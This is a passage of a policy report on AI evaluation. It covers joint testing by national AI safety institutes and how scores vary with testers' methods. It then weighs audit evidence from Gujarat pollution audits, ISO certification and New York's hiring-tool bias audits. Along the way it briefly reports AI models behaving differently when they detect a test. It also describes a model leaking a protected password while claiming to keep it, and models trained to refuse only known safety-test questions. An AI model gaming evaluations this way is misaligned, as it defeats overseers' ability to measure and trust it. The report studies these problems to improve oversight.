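| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, UK, EU and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |

The February exercise also had a strand on cybersecurity. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise by the network. The United States did not take part in the third exercise. Singapore and South Korea have since run their own smaller test of whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026).

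Adan and colleagues also determined how the institutes divided the work. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results, while others mostly translated prompts and graded answers. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, but Singapore ran them. Two institutes therefore ran the same test separately in only a small part of the work, although this is the evidence a government would most want before relying on another's result.

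### One model, three scores

The best example comes from the first exercise. American, British and Singaporean staff gave Llama 3.1 the same reading test, SQuAD2.0, in which some questions have no answer in the text and a model loses points for inventing one. They agreed on a broad strategy but wrote their own prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores:

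| Institute | Sample answers in the prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

If a regulator required a score of 80, the model would pass on the American institute's score and fail on the British and Singaporean ones. The American and British scores are 9.4 points apart, more than twenty times either institute's margin of error. Those margins cover only chance variation within one method, and the choice of method mattered far more here.

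All three scores are correct. The Americans spent extra time on their prompt, so their score is closer to what a skilled user could get from the model. The British score is closer to what someone gets from a plain request. A regulator that wants to know the worst a skilled criminal could do with a model needs the American approach. In a test of dangerous abilities, a high score counts against the developer, so a tester who makes less effort produces a result that favours the developer.

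On a test of school maths, Singapore's institute first scored the model at 89.9% and the American institute scored it at 96.4%, although both had asked for step-by-step reasoning and used the same eight sample answers. Staff shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the difference to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on how much the model could write, causes that nobody could have found by comparing the published scores alone. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

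### Graders, laws and settings

Many tests of safeguards have no single right answer, so someone has to judge each response. Testers increasingly give this job to another AI model. In the second exercise, Singapore used one such judge, and the institutes' staff then graded the same answers by hand. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 400 Japanese answers from one model, the AI judge marked 41 as unacceptable and the human graders marked 81. The humans also rejected all 41 of the answers the judge rejected, so the judge was useful as a first filter, but it missed about half of the unacceptable answers.

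The judge most often missed answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It told the user that it could not reveal the password, but that the password was not "Delta012". The judge decided that the model had kept the secret.

Human graders can be inconsistent too. The Korean team found significant disagreements among four reviewers, and sometimes the same reviewer gave a different verdict the second time. National law can also change the right answer, so an accurate result from a foreign institute can be of no use to the country that receives it. The Canadian team noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violations under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016.

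The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent behaved safely in 33% to 57% of the fraud and leakage tasks, depending on the language, and the other in 14% to 35%. One AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, and another on 23% to 41%. With results this uncertain, and only one run per language, a difference of a few percentage points between two countries' scores would mean very little.

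For the hacking puzzles, the British, European and Australian institutes first agreed on a standard set-up and then changed one thing at a time:

- Extra instructions on how to reason made no significant difference.
- Removing a single tool did not make a significant difference either. Agents that lost their Python tool often ran Python from the command line instead.
- Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, solved almost no additional puzzles.
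- Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, hurt one of the two models. Its average score on the easier puzzles fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. (The summary of the results names the wrong model.)

Repeating the tests also mattered because, on about half of the 79 easier puzzles, each model succeeded in some of ten attempts and failed in others. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

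Some failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. One puzzle gave the agents the wrong file name, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. A more capable agent might have worked around these problems, so the tests may have understated what the models could do.

Changing the prompt shifted the score by several points in the reading test but hardly at all in the hacking puzzles, so testers can't assume that a choice that had little effect in one test will have little effect in the next. Seah and colleagues recommend trying different settings on a few tasks before each full test. The figures will date quickly, because the models in all three exercises were much weaker than today's.

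### What would make a result transferable

A government that wants to use a foreign institute's test result needs to know exactly what that institute did. In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance on this, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests. Under this guidance, evaluators who compare models should always score answers the same way, but they may adapt the prompts to find the best each model can do. They should tune those prompts on one set of questions and report results from another. Otherwise they risk reporting how well the prompts fit those particular questions.

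Evaluators should also record the model's version, the company hosting it, the settings and the test code, and state how uncertain the result is. The host matters because one company can set a lower limit on input length than another, or run a compressed version of the model that performs worse. The evaluators' level of access also affects the result. If British staff tested a model with its safeguards switched off and American staff tested the public version, they could report very different risks and both be right.

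The guidance does not cover agents, attempts to break safeguards, or how to interpret results. A regulator of frontier models would probably need the most help with these topics. Two institutes could follow the guidance closely, agree that a model scored 60% on a biology test, and disagree about whether that score means the model is dangerous. The network plans to turn to agents next, according to the British institute's report on the July meeting in Seoul, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026).

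The guidance builds on a NIST draft, AI 800-2, about automated tests of language models. NIST asked for comments on it until the end of March 2026 and described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". A later draft, AI 200-2, gives organisations a method for building their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)). A bank testing its own chatbot may find this more useful, but custom tests make it harder for governments to compare results with each other.

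The network's guidance is voluntary and includes no procedure for checking whether an evaluator follows it. Following a protocol also does not prove that an evaluator is competent. In other industries, accreditation bodies check laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, a general standard that requires suitable methods, an estimate of uncertainty, and checks such as comparisons with other laboratories. An accreditor could do the same for AI testers, but would need technical experts who can recognise a bad test of an AI model.

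Repeated blind tests would be a more direct check. An organiser could take an openly available model, train it to have a hidden weakness, and send copies to several institutes without telling them what to look for. An institute that repeatedly missed weaknesses the others found would have to improve before anyone relied on its reports. The maths test did something a little similar by accident, because Singapore's low score led the staff to look for an error. The blind tests would need repeating because models and test software change every few months.

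Such checks could also exclude some members. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises, though they could not tell whether this was by choice. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate but no dedicated computing power on the public record. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would also show whether each participant could run a test by itself.

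### Agreements with developers

The network's exercises used models that were already available. An institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*.

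The American and British institutes then tested two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI. Although both institutes called these joint evaluations, NIST describes the work on o1 as "separate but complementary tests". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) likewise describes the tests of Claude as parallel. This let the institutes test more in a short period of access, but neither government accepted the other's test in place of its own.

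In both cases the developer received the findings before it released the model. No regulator appears to accept an institute's results in place of its own assessment. The EU's AI Office is an obvious candidate to be the first, because it belongs to the network and enforces the AI Act's duties for frontier developers. It could start by accepting an institute's results on a narrow question, such as how often a model solved a given set of hacking puzzles, and draw its own conclusion about the risk.

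Legal recognition of test results would change developers' incentives. At present, a developer gains little by choosing one institute over another, because no institute's result replaces a regulator's assessment. If the EU accepted British test results, a developer could offer early access only to the institute with the simplest prompts or the most lenient graders. The AI Office could prevent this by specifying the method and the minimum testing effort in advance.

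### What governments cannot show each other

Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than method. A NIST spokesperson said the agency would not publish its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI because of "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). Without seeing the agreements, other governments cannot tell what access the American institute had or which findings it may share.

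The tests can also be sensitive. According to UK AISI, the Canadian institute supports openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold dangerous details, such as questions about biological weapons or successful ways to get around safeguards. Publishing these could help attackers and let developers train future models on the questions.

These are good reasons for secrecy, but secrecy prevents the kind of checking that worked in the first exercise, when staff found the error in the maths test by reading one another's code and logs. A government could receive a foreign institute's score for a model's knowledge of biological weapons without seeing the questions, the answers or the grading. It would then have to trust the institute almost entirely, and it would probably see less evidence for more dangerous abilities.

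Governments could build some trust without exchanging everything. Staff with security clearance could visit and read the transcripts, much as American and European officials carried out joint audits under the 1998 agreement. Or the receiving government could send a few secret questions for the foreign institute to add to the test. Either option would take time, and a developer may give access for only a few weeks before release.

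### Common tests or independent ones

The main argument for a common pool of tests is that it makes results comparable. If ten institutes each write their own hacking test and get different scores, nobody can tell whether the model, the questions or the testers caused the differences. A common pool also saves work. For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, and no single institute could easily have checked them with native speakers of every language. Developers would also prefer one thorough test before a release to ten overlapping ones.

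However, if every institute uses the same tests, they will all miss the same problems. If all ten had relied on the AI judge from the second exercise, they would all have missed the same harmful Japanese answers, and their agreement would have looked reassuring. Shared tests can also miss local risks. Kenya's fraud tasks referred to M-Pesa, a mobile payment service that testers in other countries might never have thought to include.

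Developers can also tune their models to tests they know, even unintentionally. A model that has seen the questions in training may score higher than it would on new ones. A developer could train a model to refuse the exact questions in a well-known safety test while it still answers similar ones. NAAIMES also warns that models may behave differently when something in a prompt suggests they are being tested, and familiar questions could make this more likely.

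It seems best for institutes to share their scoring rules and one set of questions, while each keeps a private set. If two institutes get similar results on the shared questions but very different results on their private ones, their methods are probably consistent and the difference comes from the questions they chose. If a model does much better on the shared questions than on similar private ones, its developer may have trained it on the shared set. According to CDO Magazine, NIST plans something similar in a programme called AITE, with common datasets and scoring but test data that developers cannot use for training.

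Private questions would still need outside review, because a secret test can contain a wrong file name as easily as a public one. The institutes could let one or two other members inspect each set in confidence, which would reduce secrecy somewhat, but far less than publication would.

The institutes' written methods are converging, but their results still depend on who runs the test and how. No regulator yet relies on another government's result, so the joint exercises have not led to a regulatory gap or to forum shopping.

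## Whether certificates and audits change what organisations do

When a law or a foreign regulator accepts a certificate, it relies on whatever the auditor did. Recognition extends the benefit of audits that lead companies to run safer systems, but it only saves companies paperwork if they can pass without changing anything. Hardly anyone has studied whether AI audits change what companies do, but researchers have studied environmental certificates for more than twenty years, and one team tested environmental audits in a large experiment.

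### Certified factories and their emissions

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. An organisation sets up a system for managing its effects on the environment, and an outside certifier checks it. The standard does not limit how much a factory may emit.

*Covenants with weak swords* (2005), by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash, compares more than 3,000 US facilities that the Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the standard's monitoring and penalties are weak. In a companion study of nearly 3,700 facilities, Potoski and Prakash (2005) found that certified facilities also complied with the law better than they would have without certification.

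Such comparisons are hard to interpret because facilities choose whether to certify. A factory with a conscientious manager may apply for a certificate and cut its emissions, but it might have cut them anyway. Conversely, a heavy polluter may certify to calm its neighbours or attract fewer inspections. Potoski and Prakash therefore accounted for each facility's past emissions and violations, and adjusted statistically for the possibility that the decision to certify was linked to performance. These steps make the result more credible, but they cannot fully replace random assignment. If a factory hired a better manager just before it applied, the certificate would still look more effective than it was.

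A study published in 2011 came to a less favourable conclusion. Certified facilities as a group did not differ significantly from uncertified ones in environmental performance. Only those that had implemented the standard well did better than uncertified facilities. Some firms apparently wanted the reputation that comes with a certificate but did little of the work.

Sorting facilities by how well they implement the standard does not remove self-selection, since a well-run factory is likely to be good at both following standards and controlling pollution. The 2011 result is therefore weak evidence that following ISO 14001 lowers emissions. It is better evidence that the certificate alone is a poor signal, because good and bad implementers hold the same certificate.

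Other research is also divided. A study of 583 listed companies in 46 countries between 2009 and 2018 found that certification reduced carbon emissions relative to a company's size, while several other studies found no relationship between certification and environmental performance. Thousands of factories can improve on average even if many of them don't improve at all, so a regulator that accepts one factory's certificate needs to know whether that factory improved.

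An authority can therefore leave a regulatory gap if it accepts an ISO 14001 certificate as proof of low emissions. These studies do not show forum shopping or convergence.

### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where a court introduced compulsory environmental audits for highly polluting plants in 1996. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator.

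The scheme's safeguards would look respectable in most industries. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their licence every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could not keep the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and at most plants the measurements alone should have cost more than that, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

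Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe how they tested a different system with the regulator's help. They studied 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

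- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

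Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Duflo and colleagues could compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimney or the drain.

| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
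| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29% | About 5% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have favoured figures just under the limit because these showed compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although readings still clustered just below the limit.

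Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, where their incentives were different. This suggests that the new rules did more than attract honest auditors.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including those that had not filed a report. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

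The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in less than 10% of cases when readings were up to one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when they were more than ten times the limit.

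A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the measured difference. Capping their readings shrinks the estimated fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the high readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations and other samples from them also showed heavy pollution.

They estimate that the new system costs around $1,300 per plant, including the plant's spending on cleaner equipment, and brings a benefit of $7,300. They call these figures tentative because they had to borrow estimates of the damage pollution does. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

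Every plant under the new rules got all of the changes, so it is impossible to say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The changes also depend on one another. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could simply pocket a higher fee. Repeated readings would achieve less if plants could still choose their auditor, because a reputation for leniency would still attract customers. An auditor whose fee did not cover the laboratory costs would still be tempted to invent figures.

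In Gujarat, licensed and qualified auditors falsified readings on a large scale, so checking auditors' competence, as accreditation does, is not enough to keep them honest. The low audit prices and false readings are strong evidence that plants were forum shopping among auditors. The false readings also let plants meet their duty to report with figures that bore little relation to their pollution.

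### Bias audits that few employers posted

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires outside audits of some AI tools. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

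For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 (about 5%) had posted an audit and 13 (about 3%) a notice. This does not prove that the others broke the law, since some may not use automated hiring tools and the rest have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers theirs. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. A recruiter who gives a software score the same weight as an interview could conclude that no audit is necessary, and outsiders cannot easily check that conclusion. Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, concludes in *New Research* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the audits.

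A larger search also found few audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports by 11 known auditors. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had posted one, although more than 98% use applicant-tracking software, which often includes automated screening.

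### What the bias audits measured

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that particular law. At least one group had a ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

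Many of the ratios are also unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked information on the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the true selection rate for women would be 45 ÷ 150 = 0.3 and the ratio would be 0.6. Under this worst-case assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that applicants with missing data had the same mix of sex and race as the others, the share was 28%.

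Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows test data when there is too little real data, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor generated the applicants' scores at random by computer, so the results could not show how the tool treats anyone. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers. A company may therefore post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if it sets a much higher cut-off score than the other employers.

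One auditor said that tools had "passed" its standards in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. An employer with a bad result might not publish it or might stop using the tool, so the published audits probably give too favourable a picture.

It is hard to tell whether the law made any tool fairer. Of 25 reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024, and some employers replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address. The reports often left out the tool's version. If a ratio rose from 0.75 to 0.85, a reader could not tell whether the vendor had improved the tool or the auditor had used different applicants.

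### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the first two years of enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In Gujarat, too, someone else discovered the falsehoods by repeating the work.

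The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants may not know that software scored them, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence of how many employers comply.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints properly, consult the city's technical experts and examine bias audits more thoroughly. It declined to look for violations without a complaint or to fully investigate the ones the Comptroller had found, saying that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt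 work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and so gains if employers expect stricter enforcement.

WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert, describes changes at the department since then, including a new commissioner, a larger budget and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, so the total would soon be large for an employer that had ignored the law since 2023. It is unclear whether the department has brought any cases under Local Law 144.

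An employer can satisfy the law with random scores or other companies' data. Employers can also avoid the law easily because they are free to decide that their tools are exempt. However, there is no documented case of an employer seeking out a lenient auditor, and no sign of convergence.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification has changed

No published study appears to have measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 certification changes how a company's AI systems behave. The earliest certificates are only now due for renewal. Certified companies can describe new committees, inventories and procedures, but with ISO 14001, researchers could not use this kind of evidence to tell good implementers from bad ones until they looked at what the firms did.

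A useful study would measure an outcome that matters to the people affected. For recruitment software, independent testers could measure how each product treats older applicants before certification and again a year later. A government that subsidises certification for small companies could choose the recipients by lottery and compare them with the companies that lost, which would deal with self-selection better than any adjustment afterwards. Until such a study is done, laws that reward certification are based on their drafters' expectation that it works.

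### When an audit changes conduct

The Gujarat results make sense if a plant compares the cost of fixing a problem with the penalty it expects for leaving it alone. In symbols, it pays to fix the problem when

p × q × F > C

where p is the chance that the audit reveals the problem, q is the chance that somebody acts on the report, F is the cost of the penalty and C is the cost of the repair.

In an invented example, a plant could repair its water treatment for 200,000 rupees and would lose 1 million if the regulator shut it down. If the pollution is severe, the regulator acts on 70% of reports. A lenient auditor has a 20% chance of reporting it, so the expected penalty is 140,000 rupees and the plant does nothing. An honest auditor has an 80% chance of reporting it, which raises the expected penalty to 560,000 rupees, and the plant pays for the repair. If the pollution is only slightly over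 the limit, the regulator acts on 10% of reports. The expected penalty is then only 80,000 rupees even with the honest auditor, so the plant does nothing. This matches what happened in Gujarat, where better auditing led only the worst polluters to clean up.

Auditors weigh their interests in a similar way. They may lose a client if they report honestly, and a false report harms them only if somebody is likely to discover it. An audit must therefore meet five conditions to change conduct, and current AI schemes meet few of them.

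| Condition | Gujarat's new rules | Local Law 144 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor measures the harm | Yes | Partly, through selection rates | Mostly examines procedures |
| The auditor's income does not depend on pleasing the client | Yes | No, the employer hires the auditor | No, the company hires the certifier |
| Somebody repeats part of the work | Yes, 20% of readings | Not routinely | Accreditors check the certifier's competence |
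| There is a pass mark from outside | Yes, a legal limit | No | No, the company sets its own criteria |
| A bad result is expensive | Yes, for the worst polluters | Not by itself | The company can lose its certificate |

The penalty can come from customers instead of the state. If large banks refused to buy credit-scoring software from uncertified suppliers, losing an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could cost a supplier more than a fine would.

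A company may also fix a problem because an audit made its managers aware of it. A vendor that had never compared its selection rates by race might be shocked by the result and correct the software without any threat of a penalty. The calculation leaves out this effect, which is a good reason to value honest audits even where enforcement is weak. But in Gujarat, plants only moderately over the limit hardly changed, which suggests that the effect is unreliable.

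### From smoke to software

The Gujarat experiment's finding about auditors is the part most likely to apply to AI. Certifiers of AI systems, European notified bodies and the auditors whom frontier developers will hire under Illinois law all have the same reason to keep clients happy as the auditors of Gujarat's textile factories. Reputation may keep some large audit firms more honest than the small ones in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues accept that this can happen in concentrated markets, but point out that reputation did not keep American financial reporting reliable.

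Random assignment would be harder to copy. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms were available to do fairly standard work. Far fewer people can evaluate a frontier model, and they may need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. A regulator could also collect a fee from every developer and pay the auditors itself, even if there were only five auditors.

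Pollution audits and AI audits differ most in measurement. The auditors and the colleges in Gujarat used the same equipment and standard procedures, so a large difference between their readings pointed to a false report. Two honest institutes have scored the same AI model more than nine points apart because they wrote their prompts differently. A regulator that punished auditors for every such difference would punish some for using a better method. To avoid this, it would have to set the method in advance, as pollution regulators do, at least for the part of the audit that someone else repeats.

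Software audits are easier to check than smoke measurements. The colleges had to return days later, when the plant might have been burning different fuel. An auditor of recruitment software can keep the exact version, the applicants' data and the code, so a second auditor can run the same test again. A reviewer with those files would have needed only minutes to spot the random scores in some New York audits. Such checks are possible only if the law gives the reviewer access to the files, and they show only whether the first auditor reported the test correctly. The test itself may still have been poorly designed.

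Companies can also behave better while an auditor is present. Plants in Gujarat knew the dates of their audits and could run their pollution controls on those days. A software company could submit a more careful version than the one its customers use, and some AI models behave differently when they detect a test. Auditors can make it harder to submit a special version by sampling the product in use, as the colleges did with their unannounced visits. Changes in the model's own behaviour are harder to prevent, because the model may detect a test even when the company doesn't know about it.

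The results apply best to frequent harms that an auditor can count, such as unfair rejections by hiring software or missed bleeds on a scan, and poorly to rare catastrophes. A factory emits pollution every day, but a frontier model may never help anyone build a weapon, so a developer with weak safeguards can have the same clean record as one with strong safeguards. Auditors therefore have to test for dangerous abilities and try to break the safeguards, with no legal limit to compare their findings with. Paying auditors independently of the developer and repeating tests would still make bad results harder to hide, but would not establish which results are bad enough to stop a release.
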